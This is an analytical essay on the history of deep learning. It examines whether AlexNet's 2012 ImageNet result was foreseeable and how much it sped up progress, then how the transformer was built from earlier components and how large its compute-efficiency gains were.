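Conviction alone had not been enough before. Dean was convinced in 1990 but underestimated the computing power needed by a factor of more than ten thousand. In speech recognition, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe "heroic efforts" by two groups that ran neural networks on special hardware and matched the best existing systems, but did not win over the field. Several leading speech groups took up neural networks again only after 2009, when two graduate students with Nvidia GPUs slightly beat the best result on a standard test. The earlier groups had shown that the method worked, but few others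 would go to such lengths only to match existing systems.

Disbelief in neural networks is most plausible as an explanation for the three years between ImageNet's release in 2009 and AlexNet's win, when the chips and the photographs were both available. According to the prologue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, most vision researchers assumed that a system had to be carefully designed by hand, and around the time of AlexNet a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. With so few people trying the obvious combination, a three-year delay is not surprising.

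But more people trying might not have brought the breakthrough much sooner. Hinton's group believed in neural networks as strongly as anyone, yet without dropout its network of July 2012 did slightly worse than the best hand-designed system. A less committed team with the same result in 2010 would probably have concluded that the sceptics were right.

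## Was the result expected, and would it have come without AlexNet?

Recent evidence supported the sceptics. In May 2012, five months before the contest results, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that for most tasks in vision and language the best software "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". He thought further gains after that were usually very slow. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how quickly several kinds of software had improved, quotes him and gives figures that fit his view. In PASCAL VOC, an older image contest with 20 kinds of object, progress at locating objects in photographs was slow in 2011, and some scores fell.

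Davis allowed for exceptions. In a later email, which Grace reproduces, he gave Hinton's victory as an example of the "startling improvements" that sometimes occur, though he mistakenly placed it in the PASCAL VOC contest.

### What believers in neural networks wrote beforehand

Some researchers had said in print that neural networks would do better with more data or faster chips. On a slide for a 2008 workshop, LeCun wrote that "Supervised Convolutional Nets learn well with lots of data". He listed handwriting, finding faces, and recognising objects with "few classes and lots of training samples" as problems on which they already worked very well. The last of these is close to a description of AlexNet, except that the ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories.

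Cireşan's group drew a broader conclusion in March 2010, after setting a record on handwritten digits. The best network in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* had 12 million weights and no convolution, and misread 35 of 10,000 digits. The group wrote that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", and that the approach held great promise for many other visual problems. It suggested that nobody had published such an experiment before partly because deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones, and partly because a fair test could take weeks or months on an ordinary computer.

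Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford made a similar guess about photographs in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). They suspected that networks had learned to detect edges but not whole objects partly because slow training had pushed researchers into using small datasets and small networks.

Sutskever expected accuracy to grow with the amount of data, according to Hsu. That account dates from 2025, but it fits what he did in 2011, when he persuaded Krizhevsky to work on ImageNet for a year. He had evidently committed a lot to the idea, though neither he nor any of the others seems to have written down a prediction of when they would win or by how much.

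### Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Others had put dates on their expectations by extrapolating the speed of computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making the basic argument in 1978. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he blamed the poor state of computer vision largely on machines that were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" to match the human nervous system.

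Twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, turned the argument into a forecast. He started from the retina, which he estimated makes about a million detections of edges or motion in each image and handles ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

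The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030.

He also noticed that programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built feature detectors in the late 1980s, and that newer ones learned from examples once computers were about ten times faster. He expected learning of all kinds to matter more as machines improved. Image recognition changed in much the same way in 2012, when learned features beat hand-designed ones.

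Moravec's figures can be checked against AlexNet. He put the computing power available to a single AI program at 500 million instructions per second in 1998, doubling every year. At that rate it would have passed 3 trillion late in 2010. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards had a combined peak speed of about 3 trillion operations per second. If an operation counts as an instruction, which is only roughly fair, the forecast was one or two years early. Training AlexNet used less than a fifth of that peak, a speed that would have been available in 2008 under the forecast.

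Moravec was much less successful at foreseeing the method. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, where his replies to critics appear alongside Hanson (1998), he wrote that designs more specialised than neural networks "seem to be much superior for robots", and that the advantage of special chips, including graphics hardware, "may be fleeting". The economist Robin Hanson had objected that many AI researchers thought their fields lacked knowledge, not speed, in which case faster computers would not help much. Moravec answered that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". The 2012 result gives each of them some support. AlexNet needed graphics cards, but it also needed 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, which are a way of supplying a program with knowledge.

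Schmidhuber's forecast in *The New AI* (2003) came closer to the date. He listed what he saw as the great moments in computing: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines of the 1930s and early 1940s about a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990. Each gap was about half the one before, so he put the next radical change 25 years after the Web, in 2015. He called this a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking", and a different choice of great moments would have given a different date.

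He was more confident about what the change would involve, but he was wrong. He expected universal learning algorithms, which search through possible programs for the best one, and thought faster computers were making them practical. He contrasted these algorithms with "the limited space of reactive mappings" that feedforward neural networks offer. A feedforward network, such as AlexNet, passes its input through from the first layer to the last.

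In 2006, Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* repeated the 2015 date and added that some computers would match the brain's raw power by then. He thought the future of machine learning lay in processing sequences, such as speech or a robot's changing surroundings, rather than fixed patterns such as photographs. In *2006*, published in 2007, he predicted that fairly general problem-solvers would outdo most people in many commercially valuable areas by 2031, which he considered a trivial prediction because so many experts agreed with it. Yet in 2011 his own laboratory won its image contests with feedforward networks, which he had called limited.

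### What people remembered afterwards

Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher at Berkeley, wrote in Communications of the ACM less than five years after the AlexNet paper that his field had not believed neural networks could compete with its hand-designed methods. "I was one of those skeptics", he added. He recalls telling Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets it used. Vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR, the collections of tiny pictures on which neural network groups had done well, as toys. Malik likes to think that the conversation helped to inspire AlexNet, but he doesn't say when it took place. Hsu's account, which is compatible with Malik's, gives the main credit to Sutskever's persuasion.

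In her 2023 memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, Fei-Fei Li remembers wondering after the 2011 contest whether her own dataset, ImageNet, "was too much for most algorithms to handle". The winning score had in fact barely improved. She had planned to skip the 2012 workshop in Florence because she had a baby at home, but changed her mind when she saw AlexNet's score. Until then, she writes, most people in her field had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

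These accounts come from five and eleven years later, and people may exaggerate a surprise when they retell it. LeCun wrote closer to the event, in a 2013 email also in Grace's survey, that the whole field "was stunned", though he had an interest in the success of a method he had worked on for decades. Google's response is better evidence. Within months, it spent $44 million on a shell company consisting of Hinton and his two students. Google's own researchers had been training a very large network on photographs for some time, so the company had a good idea of what it was buying.

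### How far did the score depart from the trend?

A result can be unexpected without being far off the trend, because people may have misjudged the trend. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measured how far AlexNet departed from the trend in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The group extended the progress between the 2010 and 2011 contests in a straight line and calculated how many years ahead of that line AlexNet's score was. It was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet's was smaller.

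The answer depends on how one measures progress. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010, the figure in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, to 25.8% in 2011. Another drop of 2.4 points would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% was 7 points lower, which is 2.9 years of progress at that rate. But a straight line is a poor model, since it eventually predicts errors below zero, and AI Impacts points out that going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which counts every halving as the same amount of progress, and with 1 divided by the error, which counts each halving as twice as much progress as the last.

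| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | Expected for 2012 | AlexNet | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 16.4% | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of error (base 2, error in %) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.56 | 4.04 | 4.1 years |
| 1 ÷ error (error in %) | 0.0355 | 0.0388 | 0.0421 | 0.0610 | 5.7 years |

Rounded, these are the three, four and six years that AI Impacts reports. Grace had made the general point in 2013 that when progress slows by one measure, it always speeds up by another.

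A larger weakness is that the trend rests on only two contests. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it cannot show how much the scores normally vary, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2010 winner's error had been one point lower, at 27.2%, yearly progress would have been only 1.4 points and the jump 5.7 years instead of 2.9. Measured by 1 divided by the error, the jump would have been about ten years, which is the group's threshold. If the 2010 winner's error had been one point higher, the three measures would give 1.8, 2.7 and 3.9 years.

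A difference of one point is plausible because the test changed. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, removing some, such as "New Zealand beach", in which it was hard to mark where the object was. Some of the 2.4 points may therefore reflect a change in the difficulty of the categories rather than better methods. The calculation supports the claim that AlexNet was several years ahead of the pace of 2010 and 2011, but it can't show whether the lead was two years or ten.

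The runner-up's score suggests that even this pace overstates the older methods' progress. Its 26.2% error was slightly worse than the previous year's winning score, so without AlexNet the 2012 contest would have shown no progress. If the older methods had started improving again by 2.4 points a year, they would have needed about four years to reach 16.4%, or nearly seven if 1 divided by the error had instead risen by a constant amount each year.

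The calculation also leaves out what happened next. Relative to the previous year, the winning error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 47% in 2015. AlexNet's proportional improvement was smaller than those of 2014 and 2015, so 2012 looks more like the first year of a much faster trend than a single leap. Without AlexNet, any group that made the same switch could have started the same trend.

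### The groups that came close

By early 2012 at least three other efforts had many of the same parts. Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland had the most similar system. In August 2011 their GPU-trained convolutional networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, this was half the error rate of the human test subjects, a third that of the closest competing neural network, by Pierre Sermanet and LeCun, and a sixth that of the best method without a neural network. Eight months before AlexNet's win, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported improvements on several other standard tests from averaging the outputs of networks trained on differently prepared inputs.

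The traffic-sign victory was proportionally much larger than AlexNet's. Cireşan's error was about 17% of the best conventional method's, while AlexNet's was 63% of the runner-up's. Yet the traffic-sign result persuaded few computer vision researchers, so the margin alone can't explain the effect of the 2012 result. The Swiss group lacked a test that vision researchers cared about, and it had not worked with images as large as AlexNet's. Le and colleagues describe 32 by 32 pixels as typical for deep learning at the time, and AlexNet's input had 49 times as many pixels.

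Speech researchers, by contrast, had the advantage of working on a task that industry already took seriously. Hinton's group in Toronto had trained speech networks on a GPU in 2009, and in 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep network to cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. These systems showed that neural networks could beat a mature technology on a large collection of labelled examples. But they did not work on photographs, and sceptics in vision could reasonably reply that sound was a different problem. According to Hsu, success with images mattered because it suggested that deep learning might work for almost anything.

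Google had by far the most computing power. Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which learns by trying to reproduce its own input, so it needed no labels. One of its units came to respond to faces, and that unit alone separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Another unit responded to cats, which made the project famous.

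The team then trained the network further on labelled ImageNet photographs in 22,000 categories and reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights, without the videos, and it reached 13.6%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without the unlabelled data. But on an older ImageNet release with about 10,000 categories, the network trained from random weights reached 16.1%, slightly below the best earlier system's 16.7%, while the network trained first on unlabelled pictures reached 19.2%. Researchers who saw both results had good reason to keep working with unlabelled data.

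AlexNet's team tried a version of its network on the same older release and got the right category for 32.6% of the pictures. Google's network did worse despite using far more computing. Its run took 48,000 core-days, while AlexNet's two cards worked for about 11 card-days, or roughly 660 core-days if one card did the work of 60 cores. Google's network lacked convolution, so each of its filters had separate weights for every position in the picture. It also lacked dropout, which Hinton's group had not yet published. By 2013 LeCun was calling the cat detector "totally passé".

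### Multiple discovery

An old theory of invention predicts such rivals. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Historians and sociologists call this multiple discovery. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention depends on existing knowledge and devices as well as on talent. In their view, once the necessary knowledge and devices exist, several people are likely to be able to take the next step, so removing one of them makes little difference.

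The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only inventions that more than one person made and so can't show how common the others are. It also gives little information about how much later an invention would have come without one of its inventors, which is what matters here. Backpropagation, for example, had several independent discoverers, but few people used it for neural networks until the 1986 paper. Without that paper, the method would still have existed, but its adoption could have come considerably later.

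So there are two questions about what would have happened without AlexNet: when another team would have built a similar system, and when computer vision researchers would have been persuaded to change their methods. The evidence about rivals mostly concerns the first question.

### How long would the delay have been?

If only Krizhevsky's entry had been missing from the 2012 contest, the technique would probably have been delayed very little. Hinton's group already had dropout and the weaker network from July 2012, which another student could have improved in time for the 2013 contest.

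Removing the whole Toronto group is a harsher test, since dropout would disappear as well. That would leave Cireşan's, LeCun's and Google's groups as candidates, along with others who might have joined in. Moravec's replies to Hanson are useful here. He doubted that ten brilliant researchers with supercomputers could replace a thousand with ordinary machines, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

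If four groups were able to build something like AlexNet, and each had a 10% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 34% within one year (1 − 0.9⁴), 57% within two and 72% within three. If each group's chance were 25%, it would be 68% within one year and 90% within two. The 10% assumption fits the past better, because only one group succeeded, and only once, in the three contests from 2010 to 2012.

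Both sets of figures leave out two factors that have opposite effects. First, the groups were not independent. As Malik recalls, the few researchers who still believed in neural networks put much of their effort into learning without labels, and Google's team was still doing so in 2012. A shared mistake like this could have held back several groups at once. Second, the odds were improving every year, as graphics cards got faster, speech showed what deep networks could do, and more people learned the methods. In 2012, LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng, one of the researchers on Google's network, organised a summer school on deep learning at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles (IPAM, *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning*, 2012). The most reasonable estimate seems to be that the technique would have arrived one to three years later, between 2013 and 2015, with a shorter delay more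 likely if the Toronto group had stayed in the field.

The field could have taken longer to accept the method, since even AlexNet did not convince everyone at once. Malik, who was at the Florence workshop, remembers that everyone was impressed but argued over what the result meant. They asked whether the method could locate objects as well as name them, whether other groups could repeat the result, and what guaranteed a good solution when training finds only a local minimum. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to find out. They had their answer within a year or two, partly because Ross Girshick and colleagues adapted AlexNet's design to detect objects and got the best results on PASCAL VOC, the vision researchers' own test.

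A rival, especially one without dropout, might well have won by less, and researchers could easily have put a lead of two or three points down to tuning. In speech recognition, the leading groups moved to neural networks gradually in the few years after the narrow win of 2009. If vision had followed that pattern, the field might have taken up to three years after the first win to switch, instead of one or two. Adding this to the delay in the technique puts the change between 2014 and 2018, about one to four years later than it came.

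It is hard to argue that the delay without AlexNet would have been much longer. ImageNet was free, the contest ran every year, and the errors of convolutional networks fell by 29% to 47% a year once many people were working on them. At that rate, a narrow win in one contest would have become a wide one by the next if the winners had kept working on their networks.

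## Was the transformer put together in the same way?

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was the next large change in neural networks. By 2017 they had already taken over machine translation and image recognition, so it did not have to overcome the disbelief of a whole field. Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues at Google (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* as a system for translating English into German and French. Like AlexNet, it was made mostly of existing parts, but these were much newer than AlexNet's had been, and the team's main step was to remove a part.

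### Translation before the transformer

In the neural translation systems of the time, an encoder turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, called vectors, and a decoder used these to produce the translation one word at a time. Both were usually LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word and carry a running summary from each word to the next. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, had published an early design of this kind with two colleagues in 2014.

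The first encoder-decoder translation models packed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector limited translation quality. They kept the encoder's output for every source word and had the decoder search all of these outputs each time it produced a word, giving most weight to the most relevant ones. This operation is called attention. With it, a single network translated English into French about as well as the best phrase-based system, an older kind that relied on statistics of matching phrases. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compared simpler ways of computing the weights, including one that needs less computation because it covers only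 part of the source sentence.

By 2016 Google had joined most of these ideas in one system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes an encoder and a decoder with eight LSTM layers each, attention between the two, and residual connections. The LSTMs limited the system's speed. An LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next, so the chip can't work on all the words of a sentence at once. Wu and colleagues put different layers on different GPUs and computed attention from the decoder's bottom layer only, so that the layers above it would spend less time waiting.

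Recurrence also made distant words hard to connect. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network reaches "river" four steps after "bank", and it can't tell which kind of bank is meant until then. Decisions that need more of these steps are harder for the network to learn. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight, proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, which compares each word of a sentence directly with every other word.

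### Attention by arithmetic

Attention is a weighted average. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables of weights to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V

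Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one row per word, and d is the number of entries in a key. Q × Kᵀ multiplies each query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products for each pair. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, then divides each of these powers by their total.

Take one query, (1, 0), and two words. The first word has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value 20.

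- The query times the first key is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The query times the second key is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.
- Each key has two entries, so the scores are divided by √2, which gives 0.71 and 0.
- Raising e to these powers gives 2.03 and 1, which add up to 3.03.
- The weights are 2.03 ÷ 3.03 = 0.67 and 1 ÷ 3.03 = 0.33.
- The output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 20, or about 13.3.

The output is closer to 10 because the query matches the first key better. A small change in any of the numbers changes the output slightly, so backpropagation can find better weights for the three tables.

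The division by √d keeps this learning from stalling. The transformer's keys have 64 entries, and if the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a typical size of 1, their dot product has a typical size of √64 = 8. Suppose two words score 8 and 0. Softmax would give the first a weight of 0.9997, where its slope is about 0.0003, so almost no gradient gets through. Tanh units had the same problem at the flat ends of their curve. Dividing by 8 turns the scores into 1 and 0, the weights into 0.73 and 0.27, and the slope into about 0.2.

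Vaswani and colleagues suspect that large dot products explain why plain dot-product attention had done worse than additive attention on long vectors. Additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues and Google's 2016 system used, computes each score with a small neural network. Dot-product attention is much faster in practice because it uses matrix multiplication, for which very fast code already existed.

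### One layer of the transformer

The transformer's encoder has six layers. Each takes in a vector of 512 numbers for every word, or piece of a word, and puts out a new vector of the same size. One layer works as follows:

1. Eight attention heads run side by side. Each has its own tables of weights, produces queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, and computes its own averages.
2. The layer joins the eight results into 512 numbers again and multiplies them by another learned table.
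3. A residual connection adds the layer's original input to the result. Layer normalisation then rescales the numbers so that they stay in a steady range.
4. A small fully connected network processes each word separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, as AlexNet's units did, and reduces them to 512.
5. The layer adds its input and normalises once more.

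Words exchange information only in the first step. Eight heads can follow different relations at the same time, whereas a single head would blend everything into one average. Uszkoreit's post shows one head linking the word "it" to the two nouns it could refer to. Translating into French requires that link because the French word for "it" depends on the noun's gender.

The attention tables in such a layer have about 1 million weights and the fully connected network has about 2 million, so about two thirds of the layer's weights are in the oldest kind of neural network. The team's standard-sized transformer, called the base model, has 65 million weights, close to AlexNet's 60 million.

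The decoder also has six layers, but they differ from the encoder's in two ways. Each has an extra attention step that searches the encoder's output, using the operation introduced in 2014. Each also masks later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so no prediction can depend on words that come after it. Because the training data already contains the correct translation, the mask allows training on all its words at once. The trained system still produces a translation one word at a time.

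Attention computes weighted averages, which ignore word order, so without information about position the transformer would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. The original transformer therefore adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector, and the pattern differs for every position in the sentence.

Self-attention takes about n² × d multiplications for n words represented by vectors of d numbers, while a recurrent layer takes about n × d². For 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that is 1.3 million against 13 million. For 5,000 words, the recurrent layer needs only about a tenth as many multiplications as self-attention. For short sentences, the bigger difference is that a recurrent layer has to process the words one after another, while an attention layer can do all its comparisons at once.

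### The parts and their dates

| Part | Source | First use | Years elapsed by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified units, as revived | Nair and Hinton, 2010 | Image recognition | 7 |
| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues, 2012 | Image recognition | 5 |
| Encoder and decoder | Sutskever and colleagues; Cho and colleagues, 2014 | Translation | 3 |
| Attention | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Translation | 3 |
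| Adam, a training rule | Kingma and Ba, 2014 | Training networks in general | 3 |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues, 2015 | Image recognition | 2 |
| Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain | Szegedy and colleagues, 2015 | Image recognition | 2 |
| Subword tokens, which split rare words into pieces | Sennrich and colleagues, 2015 | Translation | 2 |
| Layer normalisation | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 | Training networks in general | 1 |
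| Self-attention | Cheng and colleagues; Parikh and colleagues, 2016 | Machine reading, comparing sentences | 1 |

Some of the parts came out of the work that followed AlexNet, such as the residual connections of ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner.

The date of attention is open to dispute, as is that of backpropagation, and Schmidhuber has argued over both. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that a linearised form of self-attention is mathematically equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which one network learns to set the weights of another. On that view, attention was about 25 years old in 2017. However, the equivalence does not cover the softmax version that the transformer uses, and *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, cites the 2014 work as its source.

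The 2017 paper added the scaling by √d, the use of several heads, the sine and cosine pattern, and above all a translation system with no recurrence. Even that system had near precedents. Uszkoreit had co-written the 2016 work with Parikh and colleagues, which used attention without recurrence to compare two sentences. Two translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already replaced recurrence with convolution. In those systems, the number of steps needed to connect two words still grows with the distance between them, whereas self-attention connects any two words in one step.

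Two of the additions compensate for what the team removed. Without recurrence, the network has no information about word order, so it needs the position pattern. Averaging over a whole sentence blurs detail, and Vaswani and colleagues write that they use several heads to counteract this.

According to a note in the paper, Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling, the heads and the position pattern, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Niki Parmar tested "countless" variants. Seven of the eight researchers met again at a public event in 2024, which NVIDIA described on its blog. Llion Jones recalled that shortly before they chose the title, they had begun removing pieces of the model, expecting its results to get worse, but the results improved. He was describing events from seven years earlier, so his account deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the model's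 design.

### Scores, training time and ablations

Translation researchers score systems with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of human translators, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores below are for a standard test from 2014. The last column gives the number of operations used in training for German, which the team estimated from training time, the number of GPUs and the speed of each GPU. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks.

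| System | English to German | English to French | Training operations for German (× 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 |
| Google's LSTM system, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and the big one for three and a half days. The base model used roughly 12 times as much compute as AlexNet, which took about 0.27 × 10¹⁸ operations to train by the count in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

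The German result is clear because the base model beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, with less training. The French result is less clear because the base model did worse than the older systems, and the paper gives two scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and the table and 41.0 in the text. At 41.0, the big model would be behind both ensembles.

The team also changed the base model one piece at a time and scored each version on a separate set of German translations:

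| Change to the base model | BLEU (base model: 25.8) |
|---|---|
| One attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of 8 | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| Learned positions instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
| Vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 512 | 26.0 |

In the ablations in "Attention Is All You Need", depth mattered most, and dropout again mattered more than most other components. But, like AlexNet's ablations, they leave out the biggest change, since the paper includes no version with recurrence restored. Every version also kept the scaling factor, residual connections and layer normalisation.

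### The old design with the new parts

In 2018 another Google group, led by Chen and Firat, kept the LSTMs of Google's 2016 system and added techniques that had come with the transformer: several attention heads, layer normalisation, label smoothing, and a training schedule that starts with small steps. Parmar and Jones, two of the transformer's creators, co-wrote the paper, *The Best of Both Worlds*. The group trained all the systems it compared in the same framework on the same data.

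| System | English to French | English to German | GPU-hours, French | GPU-hours, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, 2016 | 38.95 | 24.67 | – | – |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 1,920 | 768 |
| Upgraded LSTM | 41.00 | 28.49 | 3,840 | 1,280 |

The upgraded LSTM was slightly better than the transformer on both tasks. It beat the 2016 system by nearly four points on German while still using recurrence. In *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, Domhan (2018) independently found a similar result. Recurrent and convolutional systems came very close to the transformer when they borrowed its parts other than self-attention.

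So the improvement in translation quality came from the new parts, and removing the LSTM brought no further gain visible in 2018. Removing it did save computing, since the upgraded LSTM needed about twice as many GPU-hours as the transformer for French and 1.7 times as many for German. Chen and colleagues kept the LSTM's training time down only by using 32 GPUs instead of 16.

They also combined the encoder of one system with the decoder of the other. A transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.12 on French, better than either pure system, while an LSTM encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. Domhan likewise found that self-attention mattered much more in the encoder than in the decoder. Both groups would have had good reason to keep recurrence in the decoder, yet language models today usually use a transformer decoder with no encoder.

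Removing techniques one at a time gave further evidence that the parts depended on one another. Without multi-head attention, the transformer lost 0.9 points and the LSTM about 0.6. Without layer normalisation, neither could complete training.

### Measuring the gain in compute

The benefit of removing recurrence is clearer in compute than in BLEU points. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown used this measure to find a 44-fold gain over AlexNet. If an LSTM needs 800 operations to reach some level of performance and a transformer needs 100, the transformer's gain is 8.

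In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the training compute figures in the 2017 paper to put the transformer's efficiency gain at 20 to 50 times. The lower figure comes from dividing the ConvS2S ensemble's 77 quintillion operations by the base transformer's 3.3 quintillion, and the upper one from a similar division for French. Neither comparison involves an LSTM, and comparing against an ensemble enlarges the gain, because this one took eight times as much compute to train as a single ConvS2S network. On German, the gain is about 3 times over the single network and 7 times over Google's single LSTM system. Both are lower bounds, since the transformer also scored at least two BLEU points higher.

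*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results for 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones. Its median estimate of the gain is 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Giving a single figure means assuming that the gain is the same for small and large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training transformers and LSTMs at many sizes. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The group trained all the models on the same web text and searched for the best step size separately for each design. The LSTMs had one layer, because two-layer versions did worse at every size the group tried.

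They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A loss of 5.3 means that a model typically gives the correct piece a probability of about 0.5%, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1.2%. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is never fully predictable, and the group estimated the floor at 1.9. Above the floor, the best results for each design follow a simple curve, where C is the number of training operations:

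LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Because of the small difference in exponents, an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much compute to halve the part of the loss above the floor, while a transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much. The transformer is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that its gain grows with scale. Multiplying the LSTM's compute by ten raises the gain by a factor of 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9.

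| Comparison by Gundlach and colleagues | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer over LSTM, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Modern transformer over LSTM, loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Modern transformer over LSTM, extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | about 77 |
| Modern transformer over one with the features of 2017 | 1.33 |

The last row is for a transformer in which the group reversed four later changes, to the fixed rule in the small network, the normalisation, the position pattern and the schedule of step sizes. The 7.9 in the first row includes these changes, so the 2017 design alone was worth about 6 at that level. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the later changes do not become much more valuable as models grow.

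The gains from the four changes, measured one at a time, multiply to 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33, or 2.7 when Gundlach and colleagues compared single training runs instead of fitted curves. They explain the gap by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping single parts therefore makes each one look more important than it was. The same caution applies to the ablations of AlexNet and the 2017 transformer, which also changed one part at a time.

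### Extrapolating from small models

The first two rows of the table are based on models that the group trained. The largest of these had fewer than 30 million weights, less than half as many as the base transformer of 2017. The figure of 77 is an extrapolation and holds only if the curves continue. Given their exponents, it corresponds to about 30 times as much compute as the figure of 29.

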